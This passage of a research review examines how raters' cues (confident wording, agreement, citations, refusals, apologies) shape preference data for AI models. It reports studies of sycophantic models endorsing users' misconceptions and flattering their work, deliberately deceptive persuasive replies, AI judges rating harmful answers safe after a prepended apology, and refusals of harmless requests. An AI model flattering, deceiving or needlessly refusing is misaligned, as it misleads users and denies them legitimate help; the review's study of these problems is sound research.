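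The researchers could do this only because they knew which turns were wrong. When they placed the hedges according to the AI's own uncertainty, 29 were on wrong turns and 13 on correct ones. Acceptance of the wrong turns fell by 16 points, but the difference was not statistically significant, and acceptance of correct turns fell by a similar amount. With so few turns, the experiment can't rule out a modest benefit from these hedges, but people seem to have become warier without getting better at telling wrong turns from correct ones.

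Zhou and colleagues also ran a 50-round version of their trivia game in which participants found out after each answer whether the AI was right. They gained a point for relying on a right answer and lost one for relying on a wrong answer. When confidently worded answers were always right and hedged answers were always wrong, participants learned to follow the wording almost perfectly within about 20 rounds. Rating ordinary answers is harder because many cues compete and none is perfectly reliable.

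Another group saw five confident wrong answers during the first 20 rounds, after which confident answers were again always right and hedged answers always wrong. They relied on 73% of the confident wrong answers. Their accuracy in the later rounds was 86%, compared with 97% across the whole game for people who never saw a misleading answer. A third group saw five hedged right answers instead, and their accuracy recovered to 98%. Each group had only 25 people, but the results suggest that a few confident errors can make wording less useful to people for some time, even after it becomes reliable.

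## Do raters reward agreement and citations?

Like a confident tone, agreement with the user and citations can make an answer look right. In the regression on HH-RLHF, matching the user's beliefs was among the strongest predictors of raters' choices. But users are often right, so that result can't show whether raters would choose agreement over the truth.

### A correction or a persuasive error?

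Sharma and colleagues tested this with 266 misconceptions. About half came from a podcast on dubious health claims and from TruthfulQA, a set of questions people often answer wrongly. GPT-4 suggested the rest, and one of the researchers checked them. In each prompt, a user stated the misconception and asked for a comment.

The team compared three kinds of reply. A bare correction was a single sentence, such as "I don't think that's right." An explained correction was a paragraph refuting the misconception. A sycophantic reply was a paragraph arguing that the user was right. To make the sycophantic replies persuasive, the team told a model to deceive the reader subtly, generated 4,096 attempts and kept the one that a reward model scored highest.

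The team also sorted the misconceptions into eight levels of difficulty, using Claude 2's estimate of how likely each was to be true. The easiest level includes the claim that sound can travel through a vacuum, and the hardest includes the claim that the sun looks yellow from space.

The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored the sycophantic reply above the bare correction for 95% of the misconceptions. This is weak evidence that it rewards agreement, because the sycophantic reply was a full paragraph and the correction was a single sentence. When the correction included an explanation, it usually scored higher than the sycophantic reply, but for the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic reply still scored higher 45% of the time.

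Crowdworkers then chose between the explained corrections and the sycophantic replies, without looking anything up. Five people judged each pair, which gave 1,330 choices. They usually preferred the correction, but less often as the misconceptions got harder. Sharma and colleagues plot the human preference rates for each difficulty level but don't state the figures.

The experiment is a stress test, so its error rates don't show how often raters prefer falsehoods in ordinary data. The team describes choosing the best of thousands of attempts for the sycophantic replies, but doesn't describe doing this for the other replies. Some of the hardest "misconceptions" are debatable, such as the claim that learning foreign languages improves critical thinking, and the researchers accept that a few may be true. A rater who agreed with the user on one of those may not have made a mistake.

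The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of agreement. The sycophantic reply agreed with the user, but it was also persuasive, and raters who couldn't check the facts might have believed it whatever the user had said. To separate the two effects, researchers could show raters the same paragraphs in reply to a neutral question, such as "Is the sun yellow when viewed from space?" If raters chose the false paragraph just as often, its agreement with the user would have had no effect.

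### Judging your own conversation

The crowdworkers were judging replies to someone else. Suppose a user writes that pellagra comes from a lack of thiamine, and the chatbot replies that this is correct. The user is told they were right, but a contractor rating the exchange sees a chatbot agreeing with a stranger. OpenAI's contractors rate answers to other people's prompts, while Arena votes and thumbs-up clicks come from the users themselves.

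The difference is not always clear in practice, because a response that endorses the thiamine story also agrees with any contractor who believes it. This probably happens more often with misconceptions that many people share.

Unlike outside raters, users also know what they wanted. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) studied votes on a part of Arena where the models can search the web. Three experts judged 100 of the comparisons and, leaving out ties, agreed with the user's vote 68% of the time. Some of the disagreement may reflect needs the user never wrote down.

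Researchers sometimes ask third parties to judge dialogues as if they were the users. *How Stylistic Similarity Shapes Preferences in Dialogue Dataset* (2025) did this, and also collected judgments of the same dialogues from the people who took part in them. Imagining themselves as the user may be enough to make agreement appealing to third-party raters.

### How do people rate an AI that takes their side?

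*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people. In the first two, participants imagined being the person in a dispute whom members of a Reddit forum had judged to be in the wrong. They then read a reply that either endorsed or disapproved of that person's behaviour. In the third, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives in an eight-turn chat with an AI that either took their side or didn't.

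The table shows how much higher or lower the ratings were, on seven-point scales, when the AI took the participant's side.

| Experiment | Participants | Quality of the reply | Would use it again | Felt in the right | Willing to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, warm or neutral tone | 804 | +0.64 | +0.83 | +2.07 | −1.34 |
| Imagined dispute, reply labelled human or AI | 801 | +0.90 | +0.96 | +1.55 | −1.04 |
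| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +0.46 | +0.61 | +1.03 | −0.49 |

The 2025 preprint found that people preferred the AI that agreed with them, and the published version adds an experiment. Participants also trusted that AI more and often called it "objective" or "fair". They seem to have taken its agreement as evidence of good judgment. A warmer tone had no reliable effect on rated quality, so friendliness alone is unlikely to explain the preference.

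The effect on quality was no smaller when people only imagined the dispute. A contractor who tries to judge an answer from the user's point of view might therefore favour agreement too. However, the live chat differed from the imagined disputes in too many ways for a clean comparison.

The main weakness is the lack of a neutral condition. Cheng and colleagues used only approving and disapproving replies, partly because people often read neutral replies as approval. As a result, we can't tell from the ratings whether people reward agreement or punish criticism.

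In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) had 200 people discuss three policy questions, such as whether governments should ban single-use plastics, with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. One version had no special instructions, as a baseline. Another was told to put accuracy ahead of agreement, and two were told to be agreeable, one mildly and the other strongly.

On five-point scales, the accuracy-first version scored 0.78 lower than the ordinary one for respect, 0.64 lower for satisfaction and 0.52 lower for trust. The two agreeable versions scored about the same as the ordinary one. As with hedges and certainty, people penalised a lack of agreement more than they rewarded extra agreement. But the ordinary model was already very agreeable. On three sets of two-choice test questions, it gave the answer that matched the user's stated view 72% to 80% of the time.

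Naveed and Fain also tested how well each version resisted a simulated user who kept insisting on a wrong answer. The accuracy-first version finished with the right answer 81.9% of the time, the ordinary version 59.6% and the strongly agreeable one 8.7%. The study doesn't show people choosing a less accurate answer over a more accurate one, because no participant saw those exchanges and the policy questions had no right answers. The instructions also changed the model's manner as well as its willingness to disagree, so participants may have disliked how the accuracy-first version expressed its objections.

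### Too much agreement

Stronger flattery can lower ratings. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), people rated replies about personal and work conflicts. The replies ranged from critical to extremely sycophantic. Ratings rose from critical replies to neutral or affirming ones, then fell when the replies became sycophantic. In most conditions, people also found the most flattering replies less warm.

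Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, found a similar limit when people used AI to make their own decisions. Their 1,500 participants each completed ten of 30 tasks, which included investing money and forecasting the stock market. They first said which way they were leaning, and some then chatted with an AI before deciding. The ordinary AI was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument that supported the user's leaning than one that opposed it. The gap was 59 points for a version instructed to be more sycophantic. Users found this version less useful and less enjoyable, and there was weak evidence that they were somewhat less willing to use it again.

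These findings are compatible with those of Cheng and colleagues, who compared agreement with outright disapproval. People seem to prefer an AI that broadly supports them to one that criticises them, but many notice when it agrees too much. A regression that gives agreement one fixed weight would not capture this.

### When is agreement a good sign?

None of these experiments measured how often agreeing answers are right in ordinary use. Sharma and colleagues chose cases in which the user was wrong, so agreeing answers were wrong too, apart from the few doubtful items. Cheng and colleagues did much the same in the imagined disputes, but they relied on a forum's verdict, which is a weaker standard than a fact. Nobody independently judged who was right in the real conflicts.

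A model's agreement is a useful sign that the user is right only if the model would have disagreed had the user been wrong. Suppose that users' beliefs are right half the time, and that a model endorses 95% of the right beliefs and 20% of the wrong ones. When it agrees, the user is right 83% of the time. If it endorsed 90% of the wrong beliefs instead, the user would be right only 51% of the time when it agreed, so its agreement would be almost useless.

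Naveed and Fain's tests suggest that praise from some current models is closer to the second case. In 95% of the comparisons that weren't ties, the ordinary version of GPT-5.4-mini gave a piece of work more positive feedback when the user said they really liked it. The work was the same, so its quality could not explain the change in feedback.

An AI that leans towards the user can still be informative. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, the ordinary AI favoured the user's initial view but also supplied facts and some opposing arguments, and it improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations on tasks with a correct answer. A rater should look at the reasons in an answer that agrees with the user, because the agreement may only reflect what the user said.

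### Do citations win votes?

A citation lets a reader check a claim, but it can also make an answer look well researched to someone who never opens the link. Miroyan and colleagues examined this using about 12,000 Search Arena votes collected between March and May 2025.

The team used the same method as Arena's style control, adding the difference in the number of citations to a Bradley-Terry regression. The weight on citations was 0.209. If this is measured per standard deviation, as in the earlier Arena results, an answer that leads by one standard deviation in citations wins about 55% of the time against an equally strong model. The team found the largest effect for requests for analysis and no reliable effect for requests for guidance, such as help with debugging.

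Length had a weight of 0.334 in the same data. The team appears to have estimated the two weights in separate regressions, so part of the apparent preference for citations may be a preference for longer answers, which have room for more citations.

To see whether the citations supported the claims, the team took roughly 100 conversations from each of eight types of request. It downloaded the cited pages where it could, which left about 780 conversations and more than 20,000 pages. Gemini 2.5 Flash then split each answer into claims paired with links, and labeled each page as supporting the claim, contradicting it or being irrelevant. Human experts checked some of these labels.

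The regression then treated the numbers of supporting, irrelevant and contradicting citations as three separate cues. Supporting citations had a weight of 0.29 and irrelevant ones 0.27, so a one-unit lead in either corresponds to a win rate of about 57%. Contradicting citations had no reliable effect.

Users apparently gave almost as much credit for citations that didn't support the claim as for those that did, but 780 conversations are too few to rule out a moderate difference. Many of the "irrelevant" pages were on a related topic or came close to supporting the claim, so even a user who opened the link might not have noticed the problem. These are also correlations, so answers with many irrelevant citations may have won for other reasons, such as covering the topic more fully.

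Users slightly favored answers that linked to technical sites such as Stack Overflow (weight 0.073) and slightly disfavored those that linked to Wikipedia (−0.071). When the team read some of the losing answers, it found Wikipedia articles that were too broad for the question or too old for a question about recent events.

### Adding citations at random

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, tested the effect of citations by asking 303 people to put ten questions of their own to a chatbot and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. GPT-4 wrote the answers, which were at most three sentences long. Participants saw no citations, one or five. Some got links to the top search results for the answer, while others got links from earlier participants' questions.

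People trusted answers with citations more, and they trusted random citations less than relevant ones. The researchers assigned the citations by chance, so the links could not have shown which answers were right. Even the relevant citations came from a search run after GPT-4 had written the answer, and nobody checked whether they supported it.

Ding and colleagues also conclude that random citations raised trust compared with no citations, but the direct comparison they report doesn't support this. It includes answers with random citations only if participants had checked the citations. Those answers averaged 7.55 for trust, and answers without citations averaged 7.73, a difference that chance could easily explain.

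Participants checked the citations on just under 10% of the answers that had any. The researchers counted hovering the mouse over a citation, which displayed the web address, as a check, so participants must have opened and read the cited pages even less often. Checking was associated with lower trust, perhaps because doubtful participants checked more or because those who checked found links unrelated to their questions.

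People trusted answers with five citations no more than answers with one, but Search Arena users favoured the answer with more citations. This may be because Search Arena shows two answers side by side, which makes it easy to see which has more. Its answers are also longer, so extra citations may come with extra claims.

### When are citations a good sign?

Miroyan and colleagues measured whether citations supported the claims next to them, but not whether answers with more citations were more accurate. They provide some evidence that searching the web helps. Gemini models did much better on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, when they could search. On factual questions in the ordinary Arena, where the team had hidden the citations, users also preferred a model with search to the same model without it. Cited answers may therefore appeal to users partly because their content is better.

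The search models that the team tested on SimpleQA all scored between 89% and 93%, although they differed in how many sources they usually cited. On questions like these, a user could hardly have judged which model was more accurate by counting its citations.

A citation is a good guide once someone has checked that the page is reliable and supports the claim. If the pellagra answer cites a medical page for its claim that the missing vitamin is thiamine, a rater who opens the link will read that it is actually niacin, while one who only counts links will give the wrong answer credit for having a source.

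## Which cues decide safety ratings?

The standard for a safety rating comes partly from a written policy, which a company can change, and partly from a value judgment about which harms matter and how much risk is acceptable. A rater therefore cannot look up whether an answer is safe the way they could look up the cause of pellagra. Researchers can measure a cue's validity for safety only after they state the standard.

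Suppose a model refuses six requests for help with serious crimes and four harmless requests, such as one about how to kill a frozen computer program. If the standard covers only harmful content, all ten refusals are safe, and a rater who approved every refusal would be right 100% of the time. If the standard also treats refusing a harmless request as a failure, four of the refusals are mistakes, and the same rater would be right 60% of the time.

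### When raters answer questions about harm

*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) reports how US raters judged 350 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. The raters answered sixteen questions about harmful content, unfair bias, misinformation, political controversy and policy violations such as endorsing a brand. A single "yes" made the rater's overall verdict "unsafe". Raters can see whether a reply endorses a brand, so they hardly need indirect cues for that question, but misinformation is much harder to recognise on sight.

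The team removed 19 of the 123 raters for poor work, such as giving every conversation the same label. The other 104 each rated all 350 conversations. In-house safety experts, who also define the guidelines for raters, labelled the same conversations. The majority of raters disagreed with the expert label on 34% of the conversations. In most of these cases (30% of all conversations), the experts said "unsafe" and the majority said "safe".

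Majority voting may explain part of this gap. If 40 of the 104 raters find a conversation unsafe, the majority verdict is still "safe", although a cautious developer might want to act on those 40 votes. Raters also worked quickly, taking a median of two minutes to read a conversation and answer all the questions about it.

The raters missed many violations if their job was to apply the company's policy, but if they were there to represent the public, another role Coyne describes, the experts may have been too strict.

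Aroyo and colleagues also compared agreement within racial and ethnic groups. Latine raters had the highest inter-rater reliability, a measure that usually corrects for chance agreement. White raters agreed most when the team counted how many chose the most popular answer, but a group can score well on that count just because its members call most conversations safe.

DICES has many judgments per rater and an expert criterion, which is most of what a lens analysis needs. An analyst would still have to measure the cues, such as refusals, apologies and swear words.

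### Preference votes on dangerous requests

Arena asks visitors which answer they prefer, not which is safer. But some of the visitors' prompts are dangerous or explicit, so a developer who trains on the votes is also using those votes as safety data.

Among the cues that Movva and colleagues found on Arena with their algorithm, refusal had the largest effect, with a win-rate difference of −31 points. A refusal would win about a third of the time in an otherwise even pair. In the pairs where this cue was strongest, one model had typically refused a toxic request and the other had often produced unsafe content, and voters overwhelmingly chose the less safe answer.

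When one prompt asked for an interview with a plane crash survivor who hints at having eaten the other passengers, a model that wrote it beat one that declined. Many people would call that black comedy rather than a safety failure, but few companies would allow the sexual content in other examples. Answers that avoided sexual or intimate roleplay had a win-rate difference of −14 points, and this hardly changed when the team removed every pair containing an explicit refusal. Some voters apparently wanted the explicit content and were not just annoyed by refusals.

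*How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) describes Arena traffic as dense with explicit requests and jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Voters judge replies to their own prompts, so those who asked for an explicit story have a reason to vote against a refusal, whatever they think about its safety.

The reason a model gives for refusing may matter too. In *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, Pasch (2025) trained a classifier to sort refusals in nearly 50,000 Arena comparisons. Normal answers won 36% of the time, which is below half because some comparisons were ties. Technical refusals, such as "I can't access live data", won 16%, and ethical refusals won 8%. The two kinds of refusal respond to different requests, so the reason given may not explain the gap. Voters penalized ethical refusals less when the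 prompt was clearly sensitive, such as one involving illegal activity, and when the refusal was detailed and specific to the request. They seem to have given some weight to whether a refusal was justified.

When current models refuse, they often give an ethical reason, the kind that did worst in these votes. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), models gave an ethical reason in 70% of refusals and no reason in 23%.

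People may even prefer an invented answer to an honest refusal. In an experiment in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), participants were more satisfied with hallucinated answers than with refusals. Explaining a refusal made it more acceptable, but participants were still more satisfied with the hallucinated answers.

Arena votes alone can't prove that refusals cause the losses, because models refuse some kinds of request more than others. Kireyev (2026) came closer to a causal test in *RAW* by using the randomness in how models generate text. The same model sometimes refuses a prompt and sometimes answers a nearly identical one, so Kireyev compared what users did next. In 7 of 13 combinations of model and dataset, a refusal made users 3 to 17 percentage points less likely to send another message. The other six showed no clear effect. The result supports the view that refusals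 themselves put many users off, although leaving a chat is not the same as giving a low rating.

The pattern reverses in HH-RLHF, where answers that engaged with violent or illegal requests had a win-rate difference of −14 points. The instructions probably explain much of the contrast with Arena. For part of HH-RLHF, Anthropic asked crowdworkers to provoke harmful replies and mark which of two was more harmful. The same people might well have voted against refusals if they had brought their own requests to Arena.

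### What happens when a developer reverses the votes?

To test how Arena's votes affect safety, Movva and colleagues trained a small reward model, based on Llama-3.2-3B, on those votes. They then tested it on the safety questions from RewardBench 2, in which a reward model must identify the best of several answers. It did so 8.9% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. A score that far below chance means that the reward model often distinguished safe answers from unsafe ones but ranked the unsafe ones higher.

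The team then took the 1,000 pairs in which the refusal cue was strongest, swapped the winner and loser in each, and trained the reward model again. Its safety accuracy rose, but only to 46.2%, and its accuracy on the rest of the test, including mathematics and following instructions, did not measurably fall. A small number of votes had evidently caused much of the model's poor safety accuracy.

The swapped labels replace the voters' choices with the researchers' view that a safe refusal should win. The team selected pairs by the strength of the cue and did not judge each pair separately, so the swap could also reward refusals that a reasonable policy would count as mistakes, perhaps including the refusal to write the plane crash interview. A developer who used this method would need to check whether the new reward model also favoured refusing harmless requests.

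The same swap changed Arena's rankings. Of 30 models, 16 moved by at least 50 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, gained 112, enough to turn an even contest into one it should win 66% of the time. Newer models with high rankings tended to lose points, probably because they refused less often.

When a developer mixes Arena with HH-RLHF, the opposite weights on refusal may not fully cancel. Suppose the mixture has equal numbers of choices from each dataset and both sets of raters judged the same dangerous requests. Going by the two win-rate differences, refusal would win about 34% of the Arena choices and 57% of the HH-RLHF choices, or 46% overall. The reward model would then score the harmful answer slightly higher, even though half its data came from raters who penalised harm.

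Because the requests differ between datasets, the reward model might learn both rules, favouring refusal for the blunt questions about crime in HH-RLHF and compliance for the explicit fiction on Arena. Someone who wanted dangerous instructions might then be more likely to get them by asking for them in a story. More data of both kinds would not fix this, because ordinary RLHF does not record which question each rater was answering.

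### Does the user's purpose matter?

A safety policy may allow or forbid the same request depending on what the user intends to do. *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people's ratings also depend on the user's intent. Each of the 480 participants played a chatbot user with a harmless or malicious purpose. For example, one user asked for classic jokes, either for a light-hearted book or to rework into something offensive about particular groups.

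Participants then read a response and rated it on several measures, including how appropriately it handled the ethical issues and how satisfied they were with it. Some responses complied fully. Others refused outright, refused with an explanation, or suggested a safer topic. A fifth kind, "partial compliance", gave general information without usable details and never openly refused.

The type of response strongly predicted how ethically appropriate participants thought it was, while the user's purpose had a negligible effect. Participants rated full compliance highest whatever the user's purpose, and direct refusals lowest. Partial compliance reduced positive ratings less than half as much as direct refusal did. Participants reacted more negatively when the model refused a user with a malicious purpose than when it refused one with a harmless purpose, which is the opposite of what most safety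 policies would call for.

The researchers had chosen neutral requests and screened the responses for harmful content, so this result may not show a serious failure to judge harm. Classic jokes are much the same whoever receives them, so a rater could reasonably ignore the purpose. Participants were also playing the person whose request the model had refused. A safety rater reading someone else's conversation might give the purpose more weight.

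The purpose influenced reward models more than it influenced people. When it was malicious, several models ranked direct refusal first, and they often ranked partial compliance last. The models' rankings also differed on requests that looked harmful, where two ranked full compliance first regardless of the purpose and others ranked it lower. Zheng and colleagues suggest inconsistent training as the reason, which would fit the conflict between Arena and HH-RLHF, but they didn't trace the preferences to particular datasets.

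### Swear words and dialect

The best evidence on how wording affects harm ratings comes from tweets. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) studied two collections of tweets that crowdworkers had labelled for toxicity. A program used the words in each tweet to estimate how likely it was to be in African American English, a dialect common among Black Americans. This estimate correlated at 0.42 with the label "offensive" in one collection and at 0.35 with "abusive" in the other.

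Some words that are ordinary in the dialect count as swearing elsewhere. Perspective, a toxicity detector trained on crowdworkers' labels, scored "I saw him yesterday" at 6% toxicity and "I saw his ass yesterday" at 95%, although both mean the same thing.

The correlations could partly reflect how researchers gathered the tweets. They built one collection starting from a list of hate speech terms, and Black speakers use some slurs among themselves without meaning them as insults. The tweets in dialect may therefore have contained unusually many of these words.

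An experiment by Sap and colleagues avoids this problem by showing raters the same tweets with different instructions. Crowdworkers judged whether each of 1,351 tweets could offend anyone, with "no" scored as 0, "maybe" as 0.5 and "yes" as 1. Tweets in African American English averaged 0.55 when raters saw only the text, but 0.44 when the instructions drew attention to the dialect or to the author's likely race. Raters had evidently been treating features of the dialect as signs of offence, and some stopped when they had a better explanation for the wording.

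The lower ratings aren't necessarily more accurate, because the experiment had no independent measure of offensiveness. Three-quarters of the raters were White, and some may have changed their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced. The harm from relying on these cues is clearer in the classifiers the team trained on the original labels. One flagged 46% of the inoffensive tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with 9% of those in English more typical of White users.

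There is little evidence on how dialect and swear words affect people's safety ratings of AI answers. Chatbots mostly write in standard English, so these cues may rarely differ between two answers, but they could matter when a user asks for realistic dialogue.

### Apologies and disclaimers

Models have often refused dangerous requests with an apology, so a judge might come to treat "I'm sorry" as a sign of safety, even when a harmful answer follows. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) tested this on 11 AI judges by adding a sentence in which the chatbot apologised and said it could not respond, then leaving the original answer in place. In one case, the apology came before a list of tweets claiming that aircraft spray the public with unknown substances.

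The original answer and the version with an apology added were equally safe, so a judge should have called a tie. The researchers subtracted the percentage of comparisons in which a judge chose the original from the percentage in which it chose the version with the apology. The difference was 97 points for GPT-4 Turbo and 83 for GPT-4o. Command R Plus was almost unaffected, at −2, while the smaller Command R chose the original more often, at −49. The effect was much smaller when the judges compared answers from two different models, which also differed in other ways. Adding apologies to one model's answers then changed its win rate by at most 15 points.

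Judges that agreed more with human safety labels were not always less influenced by an opening apology. If most safe answers in a test set begin with an apology, a judge can match the human labels by checking only for apologies, but it will then rate a harmful answer as safe if that answer also begins with one.

These judges all date from 2024 or earlier, but *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) reports a similar error. Given a Telugu prompt about how to run a deepfake advertising campaign with a brand's spokesperson without permission, one model gave step-by-step instructions and ended with a short section on ethics. The AI judge accepted the answer because it discussed ethics.

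No published experiment appears to have tested whether adding an apology or disclaimer to a harmful answer makes human raters judge it safer. Results from AI judges are a poor substitute, because *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation* (Pasch, 2025) found that AI judges rate ethical refusals much more favourably than human users do. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* reports that current models' refusals contain few apologies, so raters who look for an apology may miss many refusals.

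## Do raters differ, and do they know which cues they use?

Most of the cue weights so far are averages over many raters, which can hide opposite preferences. Suppose that 60 of 100 raters prefer bulleted lists and 40 prefer paragraphs, equally strongly. When two answers differ only in this respect, each of the 60 picks the list 73% of the time and each of the 40 picks it 27% of the time, which correspond to log-odds weights of +1 and −1. Together they pick the list 55% of the time, so a regression on all their choices gives lists a weight of about 0.2. This suggests that raters hardly care about layout, although every rater in the group has a clear preference.

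### A separate weight for each rater

A *random-slopes model* estimates how much a weight varies between raters. Movva and colleagues fitted one to Community Alignment, which records who made each choice:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(constant + w(rater) × difference in cue + c × difference in length)

Each rater has their own weights, w, which follow a bell curve across raters with a mean and a standard deviation (spread). The team first ran a separate regression for each rater. Because each regression uses a limited number of choices, its estimates vary more than the raters' true weights do. The team then removed the variation that chance alone would produce.

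The table shows some of the cues on which raters differed most. The last column follows from the mean and the spread if the weights form a bell curve.

| Cue | Mean weight | Spread | Raters with the opposite preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paragraphs instead of a list | −0.37 | 0.42 | 19% |
| Drafted text in prose, without an outline or template | −0.25 | 0.22 | 13% |
| Emphasis on sustainability | −0.28 | 0.22 | 10% |
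| Practical suggestions instead of ethical or social critique | +0.39 | 0.22 | 4% |

Raters disagreed most about paragraphs and lists, with a spread almost twice that of any other cue. The average rater strongly dislikes paragraphs, but the team estimates that 18% of raters prefer them (the rounded figures in the table give 19%). A rater one standard deviation above the mean is nearly indifferent, with a weight of 0.05, while a rater one standard deviation below it dislikes paragraphs about twice as much as the average rater.

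The differences between raters seem to be real. When the team split the raters at random into two halves, the same cues tended to vary widely between raters in both. Giving each rater a personal weight on paragraphs also improved predictions of that rater's other choices, though only by about one percentage point of AUC after 16 conversations. The weight on paragraphs also varied with age, education and gender, but the team reports only that these differences are statistically significant, not how large they are or which groups liked paragraphs more.

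The raters may differ less in taste than these figures suggest, because they wrote their own prompts. A list is more useful to someone asking for travel plans than to someone asking about grief, and that difference between their questions would appear in the model as a difference between the raters. Researchers could separate taste from the effect of the prompt by having every rater judge the same pairs.

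### Do experts use different cues?

Raters also differ in what they know. Xu, Song and colleagues (2023), in *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, hired 13 people with degrees in fields such as biology, economics and law. These experts compared pairs of paragraph-length answers and explained each choice, taking 15 to 30 minutes per question. The researchers then read 50 of these explanations and 50 from crowdworkers who had rated answers for WebGPT, an early OpenAI model that searched the web.

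Experts mentioned factual accuracy in 36 explanations and crowdworkers in 20. Experts gave completeness as the deciding reason in 12 explanations and crowdworkers in 6. Crowdworkers' deciding reason was more often conciseness or specific detail, which a rater can judge without knowing the subject. Both groups cited ease of understanding equally often, and it was the most common deciding reason.

The two groups judged different models' answers to different questions, so the comparison is rough. The experts also wrote about three times as much, which gave them more room to mention any factor, including accuracy.

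*Style Over Substance* (2023) compares how experts and crowdworkers judge answers with known errors. Crowdworkers' judgments of accuracy gave short answers with several major factual errors an Elo rating of 955 and short correct answers a rating of 963. That gap means they would prefer the correct answer about 51% of the time. Experts were much better at spotting the errors, though they missed some. But when judging helpfulness, experts favoured long answers more strongly than crowdworkers did.

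Karelaia and Hogarth found that experts weighted cues no closer to the ideal than novices did, but most of the studies they reviewed gave everyone the same short list of cues. With AI answers, experts can notice cues that other people can't. For example, a dietitian can spot the mistake in an answer that says pellagra comes from a lack of thiamine, while another rater notices only that the answer uses a technical term.

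Some of experts' apparent advantage may come from care rather than knowledge. *LongEval* (2023) reports a test in which raters judged whether a summary contained a planted error. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks, were right 62% of the time, when guessing would give about 50%. Freelancers with professional writing experience were right 90% of the time. The Mechanical Turk workers had all passed the site's quality filters, and the task required no specialist training.

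Experts often disagree with one another as well. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), experts who ranked research reports by AI systems agreed only 55% of the time. In the four fields where Xu and colleagues had more than one expert, agreement was fair in economics, moderate in biology and physics, and substantial in history. They attribute the disagreement to experts valuing qualities such as accuracy and completeness differently. A developer who replaces crowdworkers with experts can expect fewer missed errors, but can't expect the experts to give each quality the same weight.

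### Tired, hurried or distressed raters

The same person may also judge differently from one hour to the next. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that raters under prolonged strain come to favour replies that immediately comfort and validate the user. They describe how researchers could test this but have not yet done so.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk use made-up numbers to illustrate what would follow if they were right. Suppose that strained raters make a fifth of the judgments, and that strain makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose the comforting reply. The overall preference for that reply rises by 0.2 × 15 = 3 percentage points, however many raters the developer hires. Raters who share an employer and a schedule may also make similar errors. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200 and the correlation within each group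 is 0.1, their judgments are as informative as those of about 48 independent raters.

The measured evidence for their case comes from related jobs. Researchers and journalists have documented psychological strain among content moderators and people who label harmful material, who face disturbing content, high workloads and little support. It is not known whether preference raters work under similar strain or whether it changes their choices. The most direct prediction is that a rater's preference for validating responses grows with exposure to distressing content, but only companies have the records to test it. The two researchers plan a pilot to measure the emotional style of three versions of one open model, which could not show that strained raters had caused any difference.

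Signs of fatigue have been clearer in simpler work. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) followed three people who labelled the sentiment of texts in batches. At first they gave the same label about 1.4 or 1.5 times in a row on average. By the sixth and seventh batches this had risen to between 1.7 and 1.9, and they agreed with each other less. The increase was clear for only two of the three, and a batch with more texts of the same sentiment would also produce longer runs, even without fatigue.

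Speed is a poor measure of carelessness. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people checking AI suggestions averaged 71 seconds per item on the first three items and 48 seconds per item on the rest. But they averaged 55 seconds both on items they got right and on items they got wrong, so they may have sped up through practice.

*Tracing How Annotators Think* (De Langis, Walker and colleagues, 2025) used mouse movements to track what people read while they chose between two AI answers. Raters agreed less when they read for longer, probably because people take longer over close pairs. They agreed more when they reread an answer. Raters reread an answer in about half of the trials, usually the one they then chose, but they rarely reread the prompt. A rater who has partly forgotten the question could easily credit a well-written answer with addressing it even when it doesn't.

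None of these studies estimated how cue weights change when people are tired or hurried. *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* (2025) simulated fatigue because it found no figures for how fatigue affects particular tasks. An experiment could test the effect of hurry by randomly giving raters one minute or ten minutes for each pair, then comparing the weights on length and accuracy. If hurried raters rely more on cues they can see at a glance, the one-minute group should give length more weight.

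### When scores and choices disagree

How much weight a rater gives each cue may also depend on whether they are asked to score answers or choose between them. Bansal and colleagues compared human scores and choices for the same answers and found that the two often disagreed. The table shows how much of this disagreement comes from ties.

| Result | Share of comparisons |
|---|---|
| Scores and choice favoured the same answer | 27.3% |
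| Both were ties | 13.3% |
| Scores tied, but the choice picked a winner | 27.5% |
| Scores picked a winner, but the choice was a tie | 17.5% |
| Scores and choice favoured opposite answers | 14.2% |

Direct contradictions therefore make up about a quarter of the disagreements. But when both methods produced a winner, the winners differed about a third of the time.

Ordinary disagreement between raters could explain much of the mismatch between scores and choices. One rater's choices matched the majority of three others 62.7% of the time, counting a tie on only one side as half a match. By the same rule, the scores and choices in the table agree 63.1% of the time. So switching from scores to choices seems to change the verdict about as often as switching raters does.

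Raters' comments on individual pairs are better evidence that the format matters. In one case, raters who chose between two answers preferred the denser one and found the other dull, while raters who scored the answers separately marked the dense one down for its density. In other cases density raised an answer's score, so its effect differed between the two formats, but not in a consistent direction.

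This fits older research on decisions. The psychologist Amos Tversky described a large body of evidence that people respond in systematically different ways to logically equivalent questions about their preferences. With AI answers, the two formats also give raters different information. Someone who scores the thiamine answer alone has no reason to suspect a mistake. If the same rater sees it next to an answer that says niacin, they can see that at least one must be wrong, and may look it up.

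### Can people report their own weights?

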